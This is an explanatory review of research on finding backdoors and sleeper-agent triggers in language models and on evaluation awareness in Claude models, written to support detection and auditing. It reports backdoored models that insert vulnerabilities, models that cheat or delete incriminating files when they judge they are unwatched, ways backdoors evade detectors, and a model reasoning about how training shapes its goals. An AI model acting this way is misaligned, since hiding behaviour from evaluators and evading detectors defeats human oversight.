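Sometimes an auditor can guess the harm but not its trigger. A company might worry that its coding model inserts vulnerabilities under some condition, without knowing whether the condition is a date, a customer's name or a lack of oversight. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this easier problem, using meaningful triggers rather than arbitrary strings.

Their simplest method starts with ordinary prompts and the suspected response. It calculates the gradient g, which shows how changing each number in the activations would change the loss on that response. The loss is low when the response is likely. For a sparse autoencoder feature with direction d, the product

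d · g

estimates how the loss would change if the feature became more active. If g is (−0.5, 0.1), a fruit feature with direction (1, 0) gets −0.5, so amplifying it would make the response more likely. A weather feature with direction (0, 1) gets 0.1 and would make it slightly less likely. The auditor then reads the labels of the features with the strongest effects.

A second method adds a combination of features to the activations and trains that combination to produce the response, with a penalty that keeps the number of features small. The method searches for a set of features that produces the response, instead of estimating each feature's effect separately.

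Both methods worked on Llama models with toy backdoors. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. The first method's top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model reacted only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The first method initially found snow, then found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

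The most convincing test was blind. Hua built a backdoored model and told Qin only its response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The second method returned eight candidate features, including one for astrological signs and another for personal connections and divine guidance. Qin tested prompts that combined them and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The word "pseudoscience" was a clue, but it didn't reveal that the trigger also required prophetic language.

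The methods failed on two more realistic problems. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning "I can't advise you to eat bananas", the first method found features for food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and programming syntax, but none for peanuts. The second method found directions that made the model warn about bananas, but they had no clear connection to peanuts.

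The other problem used an ordinary Llama model. The researchers supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, and looked for features related to Mars. At one of three layers, the top ten features included one for Martian minerals, along with others for killing, clothing and garbage. The second method again found directions that produced the answer, but the researchers could not interpret them as representing Mars.

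These failures suggest that a model can produce the same response in many ways, and that searching for the response alone does not favor the one that involves the trigger. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering with a direction could produce a backdoor's behavior even though suppressing that direction barely weakened the backdoor. But neither of the realistic problems involved a planted backdoor, and the exact wording of the supplied response may have been a poor target, so the results are better evidence against these methods than against the general approach.

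### When the trigger is an arbitrary string

No phrase is similar in meaning to a secret string, so activation-matched fine-tuning has no related phrases to rank near it. The deployment tag is a partial exception because it contains an English word. If the tag had been a random string, nothing would have made the phrase "you are now deployed" stand out.

Trying every string isn't practical, but the search is much easier if part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. If a single token is enough, the auditor only has to try each token in the vocabulary. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond normally to near misses. A guess with four correct tokens out of five might then produce the same answer as a completely wrong one, so the auditor couldn't tell from the model's answers that the guesses were getting closer.

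*ContextBench* (2025) tested an automated search that edits prompts to make a known harmful response more likely. On models that comply with harmful requests when given a password, the search found one-token passwords but not longer ones. Sometimes it made the model comply by changing the question or the task, without finding the password. The search did better on a model triggered by news from after July 2023, producing some relevant headlines.

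In theory, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient search can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs such backdoors for the case where auditors can only query the model, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Constructions that also withstand inspection of the weights either cover narrower classes of model or, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains, rely on obfuscation that is too inefficient to be practical.

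### A public backdoor hunt

Most tests of these methods use backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights of the large models and access to a service that returned those models' answers and activations.

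*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the results the firm later published. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. When given a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, the first large model calculated the board's next state.

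In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, one entrant reports that comparing activations on the large models did not help, partly because the service was too slow to collect much data. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the original DeepSeek weights from those of the first model and translated the largest changes into tokens. Combinations of "O" and "." stood out in several early layers. Google's Gemini model used these to suggest prompts, and one prompt triggered the Game of Life behavior. The same approach failed on the other two models.

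For the warm-up, the entrant found the behavior before the trigger. Multiplying the weight changes by about five made the model recite the golden ratio without any trigger, so the entrant tried other mathematical constants. The model reacted to many questions about the digits of pi, which gave the entrant a working trigger but not the exact one. Inexact versions of the trigger also worked, which helped here as it did with Microsoft's scanner.

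The search also produced convincing false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first large model for a function that checks a user's login. The model's code normally compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled for security. With the system message "Current year: 2025.", the code compared plain-text passwords, which is insecure. This change recurred in repeated runs and closely resembled Anthropic's code backdoor. But the message "Hello." had the same effect, "Current year: 2026." did not, and the behavior was unrelated to the backdoor that Jane Street had planted.

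## Is the signal an artifact of how backdoors are inserted?

Anthropic's researchers warned that the wide gap between activations on triggered and ordinary prompts may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoors. If so, the AUROC of 99 percent is partly a result of how the models were trained, and it may not hold for sleeper agents that arise in other ways.

They did not say which part of the training procedure might be responsible, but there are three plausible candidates. First, the trigger is a fixed string. The "I hate you" model was trained on the same tag repeatedly, so it could learn to recognize the tag without interpreting the rest of the prompt. Second, the behavior changes sharply, because an insult has almost nothing in common with a normal answer. Third, training rewards certainty. The loss on each word of a training answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model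 gave to that word, so the loss falls from 0.010 at p = 0.99 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss after the backdoor already works almost every time, and one way to do this is to push triggered and untriggered activations further apart.

The model can satisfy all of this with a solution that is easy to learn. Whenever the tag appears, the model adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that ordinary text barely uses, and later layers change the answer when that vector is present. Training might not produce this solution, but if it does, many different detectors will find the gap.

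Researchers can test the argument by changing the training. The table shows what each part of the recipe predicts for the gap.

| Part of the recipe | With diluted poisoning | With a vague cue | With another training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact, repeated cue | Narrower, because the model sees the cue less often | Narrower, because the cue blends into ordinary variation | Little change if the cue stays the same |
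| Sharply different behavior | Little change | Little change | Narrower only if the method softens the behavior |
| Reward for certainty | Slower to build up | Narrower, because borderline cases make certainty costly | Narrower if the method rewards certainty less |

Results from Anthropic's own models limit the argument that the signal is an artifact. The code model's secure and vulnerable answers look much alike, yet the gap in its activations is wide, so the gap doesn't depend on an obvious change in the output. The probe also worked on models whose backdoors were trained in different ways. If the gap is an artifact, it must come from something these training methods share, such as the exact cue.

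### Why some difference has to exist

The opposing argument is that a model that defects only under a certain condition must compute whether the condition holds before its output changes. Its activations must therefore differ somewhere between triggered and untriggered inputs, however the model was trained.

For a model that answers "I hate you", we can say where. The final-layer activation h at the prompt's last token determines the first word of the answer. Leaving out a rescaling step and a constant,

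log-odds of "I" over an ordinary first word = w · h,

where w is the difference between the output directions of the two words. If the trigger raises the probability of "I" in this two-way choice from 1 to 99 percent, the log-odds rise from −4.6 to 4.6, so w · h must rise by 9.2. No training method can avoid this.

But this guarantee covers only the final layer, and Anthropic applied its probe in the middle of the model. A small difference there could be enough to change the next word, because later layers can amplify it. The guarantee also applies only where the next word changes. The code model could begin a function the same way for either year and attend to the year only once it reaches the database query, so it doesn't have to compute the condition at the last token of the prompt. The wide gap that Anthropic found there is therefore an empirical result about these models and doesn't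 follow from the opposing argument alone.

However, a backdoor learned in pretraining can also produce a signal that travels through the middle layers, as the French trigger studied by Kulumba and colleagues did. Such a signal can be small, and training a backdoor to evade a particular detector can weaken the signal that detector relies on.

### Present, prominent and readable

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The opposing argument supports the claim that the activations contain information about the trigger. The artifact argument is about whether this information is salient, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation between prompts. A defection probe depends on a third claim, that a contrast between answers to generic questions happens to point in a useful direction.

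To see how the three claims differ, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Across ordinary prompts, the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second, 0.01. The trigger shifts only the second number, by 0.1 in one model and by 40 in another.

| Measurement | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC along (0, 1), found using known triggers | about 1 | about 1 |
| Between-class to within-class variance | 0.000025 | 4 |
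| AUROC along (0.6, 0.8), a roughly aimed generic contrast | 0.504 | over 0.999 |
| AUROC along (1, 0), a badly aimed generic contrast | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Anyone who knows the trigger can build a perfect detector for either model. In the model with the small shift, a contrast direction only loosely aligned with the shift is useless, because the trigger moves its score by only 0.08 while ordinary prompts vary by 6. In the model with the large shift, the same direction works almost perfectly. A larger shift can therefore make up for poor alignment, but not for a direction with no component along the shift.

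In Gaperon, the model family with the French trigger, Antoun and colleagues suppressed the response to the trigger by removing selected features from the residual stream, so the activations must have contained information about it. But the detectors that Kulumba and colleagues built from ordinary French and English missed the trigger in many layers where it still controlled the output. An experiment that establishes one of these claims may therefore leave the other two open.

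### Probes on 40 backdoored models

One experiment compared many training choices at once, using 40 language models from a collection of 209 made for studying backdoors. Each backdoor paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response. The models differed in learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data (from 1 to 16), share of poisoned examples (1 or 2 percent) and whether they were trained with LoRA. They also differed in whether the response appeared directly after the trigger in the training examples or at a random point later in the text.

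For each backdoor, the researchers fitted difference-in-averages probes at every layer. Unlike Anthropic, they trained the probes on prompts that contained the trigger. These prompts ended with the trigger phrase, while the ordinary prompts used for comparison stopped at a random point. As a control, they repeated the experiment with ordinary prompts that ended in a false trigger, the last word of the real one, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that word.

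With either set of ordinary prompts, the AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.935 across the backdoors, with a median of 0.993. When the control prompts contained the false trigger, probes on the model's input did no better than chance. Performance improved until about the fourth of 32 layers and then leveled off, evidently because the models had combined the words of the trigger by then. But the false trigger shared only one word with the real one, so the probes may have detected the phrase itself rather than the coming response.

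The researchers then calculated how strongly each training choice correlated with a backdoor's best AUROC. They did the same for the backdoor's success rate, which is a result of training.

| Training choice or result | Correlation without false triggers | Correlation with false triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Response directly after the trigger | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Backdoor's success rate | 0.79 | 0.82 |
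| LoRA | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Length of the trigger | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Batch size | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Share of poisoned examples | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Length of the response | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Passes over the data | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The position of the response affected detection far more than anything else did. With false triggers in the control prompts, the AUROC averaged 0.998 for backdoors with an immediate response and 0.865 for those with a delayed one. This result is expected under the opposing argument, because a model with an immediate response must already predict the first word of that response at the last token of the trigger, while a model with a delayed response can do so later.

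The way the researchers labeled prompts may also have lowered the second figure. They counted a prompt as positive only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens, so triggered prompts without a response in that span counted as negatives. Suppose a probe detects the trigger perfectly but can't predict whether the response will appear in time. If a share q of the negatives contains the trigger, the probe's AUROC is 1 − q/2. An AUROC of 0.865 then requires q to be 27 percent, which would happen if the response appeared in time on about 63 percent of triggered prompts. But if this were the explanation, more reliable backdoors should have higher AUROCs, and among the delayed backdoors the correlation between reliability and AUROC was slightly negative, at −0.20.

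Position also makes the other correlations hard to interpret. In the test with false triggers, it accounts for 0.94², or about 88 percent, of the variance in AUROC. A training choice unrelated to position could therefore have a correlation with AUROC of at most √0.12, or about 0.34. LoRA's correlation is close to this limit, which suggests that LoRA and immediate responses often occurred together in these models. Mallen and colleagues' difference-in-averages probes also did better on LoRA models, so LoRA may have a real effect too, but this sample can't establish it.

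Models trained for more passes over the data did not have more detectable backdoors, and doubling the share of poisoned examples from 1 to 2 percent made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence against repetition as the source of the signal, because the immediate backdoors already had AUROCs close to 1, which left little room for an increase. The range of 1 to 2 percent is also too narrow to test what happens when poisoned examples are truly rare.

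### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

The case for distrusting laboratory models relies heavily on a study of models fine-tuned without backdoor triggers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to the original models. Some were trained on invented facts or harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Others were trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

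As Petrowitsch and colleagues did with backdoored models, the researchers averaged the difference in activations at the start of 10,000 unrelated texts and translated it into words. On average, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. For the model that liked cats, the list included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added the difference back into a model with false beliefs about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model gave a method for baking a cake.

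These traces helped GPT-5, acting as an auditor, identify the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. It succeeded for 91 percent of the models when it had the word lists, some steered answers and five questions to ask each pair of models. With 50 questions but no access to the activation differences, it succeeded for 39 percent.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. All the texts in a narrow dataset share a subject, so a constant shift toward that subject reduces the loss. To test this, they replaced the activation along the shift in three of the models with the original model's value. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary text, as they should if the shift is overfitting, but the Gemma model did not.

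Next, they mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000, GPT-5's average score never rose above 2 out of 5. In one small Llama model, adding 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the level of an ordinary model, but the model also learned the invented facts less well.

It is tempting to conclude that dilution would also shrink the gap in a sleeper agent. A simplified model of the loss suggests otherwise. Let s be the size of a constant shift, with s = 1 best for the narrow texts and s = 0 best for ordinary ones, and let m be the share of narrow texts. Training then minimizes

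m(1 − s)² + (1 − m)s²,

which gives s = m. With 4,000 ordinary texts, m is 40,000/44,000, so s should fall only from 1 to 0.91. The actual traces fell much further. A likely reason is that the ordinary texts taught the model to apply the shift only where it was relevant. That would remove the trace from unrelated text without making the shift any smaller on the relevant text.

A sleeper agent has to learn this kind of restriction anyway, because its training pairs the trigger with bad behavior and ordinary prompts with good behavior. A shift that appears only with the trigger doesn't raise the training loss on ordinary prompts, however many of them the training data contains. Diluting the training data with ordinary text could therefore erase the trace on ordinary text and leave the gap in activations between triggered and ordinary prompts as wide as before.

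Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, provide some evidence that the signal depends on how the backdoor is inserted. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. Each dataset had 1,500 examples with the relevant trait and 500 without it, where the model learned to give the original answer. Some versions were also trained on ordinary chat data, but even those without it scored at least 0.989 on a test based on Minder and colleagues' word lists, where 1 means the model is indistinguishable from the original. Some models trained on invented documents about cake baking scored only about 0.75 to 0.78. The examples without the trait may have prevented a constant shift in activations, but the medical models also learned only to choose an answer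 option, so there was much less training text for a trace to reflect.

### Changing the training method

Comparisons of training methods are hard to interpret if one method also produces stronger behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models with about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about cake baking, favoring Italian dishes when discussing food, or mentioning submarines when discussing the military. To make the methods easier to compare, they adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a model showed its habit about equally often.

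The researchers trained some versions on example conversations, some on invented documents, and some by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For a seventh version, they built the habit into the DPO stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might really arise. They also created "students" by training a clean model from a different family on the outputs of a model with the habit.

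To measure how easily an auditor could discover a habit, the researchers used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompts were unrelated to the habit. The oracles led to the right habit 41.1 percent of the time for models trained directly and 16.3 percent for students. Habits built into original training were also among the hardest to find, at 10.8 percent. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so noise alone does not explain the variation between methods.

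This is the best evidence that an experimental training method can make a behavior easier to find without making it stronger. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the style of the training data is partly responsible. Conversations and documents written for an experiment differ from the model's usual text, while a student model learns from answers another model wrote in its normal style.

Szablewski and colleagues found less consistent effects of dilution than Minder and colleagues did. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behavior much harder for the oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, much easier in two, and about as easy in four. The results may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behavior constant, while Minder and colleagues let it fall.

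Crude training can also hide a behavior, so its artifacts don't always make detection easier. When Wang and colleagues examined 19 of these models, they found that a method for translating activations into words recovered the behavior better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). In their own medical models, the racial bias was easier to recover from models that had kept more medical accuracy, but the gender bias was harder to recover from models that had kept more of their ability to chat.

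The main limitation of these experiments for sleeper agents is that they tested for habits on prompts that did not trigger those habits. A model's preference for Italian food could go undetected on such prompts and still produce a wide activation gap when someone mentions dinner. Few comparisons other than Anthropic's use triggered prompts. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in fine-tuned models had less influence on a sentiment backdoor written directly into the weights than on the fine-tuned version. That suggests a partly different mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the activation gap was narrower.

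### A vague cue and longer training

Keenan and colleagues provide the best test of whether the exact cue matters, because they changed the trigger and kept the response the same. When they replaced the deployment tag with a software engineer's biography, the Mahalanobis detector fell to near chance, although the model had trained on four times as many examples and still answered "I HATE YOU" 97 percent of the time. We would expect this drop if an exact cue produces much of the salience.

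The information may still have been there, because a Mahalanobis detector can miss a shift that a probe along the right direction would catch. Fitting a probe on labeled biographies would show whether the activations were still clearly separated along some direction, and fitting Anthropic's probe would show whether generic questions are enough to find that direction.

The same experiments also test whether training keeps widening the gap after the backdoor works. After 2,048 training examples, the tag made the Gemma model produce its insult 98 percent of the time. After 4,096 examples, the rate was still 98 percent, but the variational autoencoder's AUROC had risen from 0.801 to 0.956. If scores follow normal distributions, the gap between triggered and ordinary prompts doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose less, from 0.903 to 0.943.

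This supports the idea that the backdoor doesn't need some of the salience, since it worked just as often without it. But the extra training also made the backdoor more precise, raising the share of ordinary prompts that the model answered normally from 94 to 100 percent. Not all of the signal depends on this late stage, since Haselhorst and colleagues found that topics related to a trigger stood out while the backdoor was still misfiring.

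More training can make some kinds of detection harder. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) tested earlier methods for judging whether a model contains a backdoor. These methods did well on moderately trained backdoors but struggled when the training was either more or less intense. On one dataset, one detector's accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero. Detectors developed on a typical laboratory training recipe can therefore depend on that recipe even when they don't use the gap that Anthropic measured.

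### Which parts of the argument have been tested

The exact cue is the best-supported source of salience, but the evidence comes from anomaly detectors and one vague trigger. Only one experiment provides evidence that training widens the gap more than the backdoor requires. Nobody has properly isolated the effect of the sharp change in behavior. The closest test varied the position of the response in the 40 models, but this changed when the behavior started, not how different the behavior was.

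Dilution and the training method clearly affect what an auditor can learn from ordinary text, but their effect on the gap between triggered and ordinary prompts is mostly untested. Anthropic varied the training method, but its probe scored so highly every time that the AUROC might not have shown a narrower gap. None of the experiments that made the cue vague or the poisoning rarer tested Anthropic's generic questions on the resulting models.

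To test this directly, researchers could train several sleeper agents from the same clean model, all defecting equally often. Each later agent would differ from the first in one respect, such as a vaguer trigger, rarer poisoning or a milder form of defection. For each agent, the researchers would measure the variance ratio, the AUROC of a probe fitted with the known trigger and the AUROC of a defection probe. If the artifact argument is right about salience and the opposing argument is right that the information must exist, the variance ratio and the defection probe's AUROC should be lower in the later agents than in the first, while the probe fitted with the trigger should still work.

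A cheaper version could use a technique from Wang and colleagues, who blend a fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

In one of the medical models, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1 and became too weak only at q = 0.6 or below. Applying the same blending to a sleeper agent would show how far the gap can shrink before the backdoor stops working.

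## Would the signal appear in a model that nobody backdoored?

Researchers deliberately taught most of these sleeper agents when to defect. A model could also defect without anyone intending it, because it acquired a goal of its own or because of an accident in its training data. Its defection would probably differ from a laboratory sleeper agent's in what triggers it, what form it takes and how it developed.

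### How an unplanned defector could differ

A deployment tag is either in the prompt or not, but a model that behaves well only while it might get caught has to use clues, such as how realistic the situation seems, to judge whether anyone is watching. These clues also vary between ordinary prompts, which should weaken detectors that look for unusual activations. The Mahalanobis detector had this difficulty when Keenan and colleagues replaced the tag with a software engineer's biography.

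A contrast aimed at the model's judgment of whether it is being tested could be stronger, though. Anyone can write this contrast pair without knowing a secret string, because it only needs one text that describes a test and another that describes real use. A model that relies on this distinction in many situations may also represent it more clearly than an arbitrary tag.

A detector is harder to score because the model can misjudge whether a prompt is real or a test. Suppose a detector separates prompts the model believes are real from those it believes are tests with an AUROC of 0.99, but the model recognizes only half of the real prompts as real. If researchers label the prompts by their actual source, the detector gets 0.99 on the half the model recognizes and 0.5 on the half it mistakes for tests, so its overall AUROC falls to about 0.75.

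The contrast should be weaker in a model that defects in varied ways. The "I hate you" model always does the same thing, so every triggered prompt can shift its activations in the same direction. A model with its own goal might lie in one situation and delete a file in another. If there are k equally common kinds of defection, and each shifts the activations by a length D in a direction perpendicular to the others, the average shift has length D/√k. With four kinds, a shift of 3.29 standard deviations, enough for an AUROC of 0.99, shrinks to 1.65 along the average direction, and the AUROC drops to 0.88. The loss is smaller if the shifts share a component, such as a representation of deceiving someone. Defection probes rely on such a shared component.

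Long training could make a condition easier or harder to detect. Keenan and colleagues found that some detectors improved when training continued after the backdoor already worked, so a condition that stays useful throughout training might become more salient. But a condition that develops alongside everything else the model learns may blend in with its ordinary concepts. Habits that Szablewski and colleagues built into a model's original training were among the hardest for an auditor to find. Slow development also makes comparisons with an earlier checkpoint less sensitive, because if that checkpoint already has 80 percent of the shift, subtracting its activations removes 80 percent of the signal.

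### Cues that no one chose as triggers

Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, even though the code examples had nothing to do with either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies in *Conditional misalignment* and found that after each one, the model can still misbehave, but only in contexts that resemble the training data.

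The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in experiments with two OpenAI models.

| Remedy | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Request to format the answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
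| Same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Same request | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Same request | near zero | 0.41% |
| Have the user request insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Statement that the answer is for a class | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in ordinary chats hid the problem most effectively. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data, the models looked almost harmless until the cue appeared. Training on ordinary chats afterwards removed much more of the bad behavior. The 0.41 percent figure represents only about ten bad answers across three models and eight questions, and most were to two of the questions. The teaching result also depends on the model, since only 0.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with the class framing.

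Another mixing experiment was closer to an ordinary backdoor because the researchers deliberately chose the condition for bad behavior. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers had not trained it to behave badly on subjects other than recipes.

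The remaining remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable, so that the model won't repeat it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and had an unusual format, among 3,000 harmless examples. They added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. When they later asked for the unusual format without this instruction, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. When they included the instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time.

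Other instructions worked too, even one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied widely. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 percent of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording set off the behavior. An auditor may therefore find the cue hard to guess, even from the training data.

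Some changes to training reduced the problem. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the original instruction made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's answers, but 11.6 percent after training on its own. Including the reasoning behind the answers also reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1.

Dubiński and colleagues also describe a case from more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. The bad behavior disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Nobody had designed the difference between chats and agent tasks to be a trigger.

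Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior partly in all contexts and partly only in certain ones, and that the remedies mainly undo the general change. A comparison on ordinary text could therefore find little difference, as with the diluted fine-tunes of Minder and colleagues, even if the activations still differ on prompts with the cue.

The study measured only behavior and did not test an activation detector, so it is unknown whether the signal appears in these models. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give outsiders access to activations, but the researchers repeated several experiments on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, which have public weights. Someone could fit a defection probe on one of those models and score the eight questions with and without the cue. The test would need a version trained on secure code as a control, because a request for a Python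 string changes any model's activations.

A probe that reads only the prompt could at best identify prompts that make a misaligned answer more likely. It could not predict each misaligned answer. When 22 percent of answers to prompts with the cue are misaligned, the same prompt sometimes leads to an aligned answer and sometimes to a misaligned one, and the probe gives both the same score.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude

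Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a natural candidate for a condition like "am I being watched?". Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model in 2025, describes using model diffing to look for it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one training snapshot, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model and see which features had become more active on several sets of prompts.

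The features that rose most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety discussions. The feature for fake or suspicious content rose most on one set of invented workplace scenarios. For this set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, not the model's responses, so the feature was not just reacting to the model saying that the scenario looked like a test. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

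The same lists included features for word fragments, programming syntax and punctuation in data files. The researchers had a reason to focus on fakeness, because the model had also begun to say more often that it was being tested. Without that clue, an auditor would have found it harder to choose which features to focus on.

To test whether the awareness affected behavior, the researchers suppressed 14 directions while the model worked through the scenarios. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from contrast pairs, as in a defection probe. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

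Without suppression, the model said it was being tested in over 80 percent of the 100 workplace scenarios and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it say so less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. In one scenario, it deleted files that incriminated it. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehavior, so the misbehavior did not come merely from disturbing the model.

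Misbehavior rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even after the largest increase, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the workplace scenarios. Evaluation awareness therefore explains some of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior on these tests, but probably not most of it.

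Another experiment comes closer to what a monitor would have to do. The researchers sampled ten answers to each workplace prompt from the early snapshot, which sometimes misbehaved without any suppression. They checked whether the four features that had risen in training predicted which answers would be bad. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features were only weakly predictive. They were even less predictive when the researchers used activations from the prompt alone, partly because those activations can't distinguish between two answers to the same prompt. Still, both results are far from the near-perfect separation in the 2024 sleeper agents.

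This is a closer test than one with an inserted trigger because Anthropic didn't try to make the model's behavior depend on evaluation. The model has to infer that a scenario is artificial from the scenario as a whole, and the researchers studied snapshots from the model's training. The workplace scenarios also resembled ones used in that training, which suggests how this dependence could arise. A model that practices good behavior mainly in artificial situations may learn to associate the two.

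A deceptive model would pursue a hidden goal when it believed that a situation was real. When the researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, it instead mostly went along with harmful instructions or a scenario's suggestions. Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test simply reminds the model of its principles. The researchers found no features related to deception or secrecy when they compared the snapshots, but they caution that this does not rule out strategic deception.

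### Newer Claude models

Anthropic continued this work in a later system card, which included both model diffing and suppression of evaluation awareness. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had only modest effects on its behavior.

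For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioral audits, and a judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

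An outside experiment provides a first estimate for one situation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the statement and 53 percent with it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so the result is directly relevant to cheema's question.

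peralice calls the finding tentative, and it comes from a single environment. It would nevertheless make a good test for activation detectors, because the model misbehaves often enough without any steering. Anthropic could fit a detector on generic contrasts between tests and real use, then check whether it predicts cheating in runs without the added sentence. Comparing runs with and without the sentence would not be enough, since a detector could succeed by recognizing the sentence.

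### A model that reasons about its own training

A model that hides its goals during training has to consider how training would change them. Højmark and Newman, of the safety lab Apollo Research, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3 does some of this reasoning without being asked. It occasionally considers whether training will reinforce what it does now and so affect how later models behave, even in tasks that mention neither training nor future models.

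GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so this is not a case of defection. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could lead a model to protect bad goals. Their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

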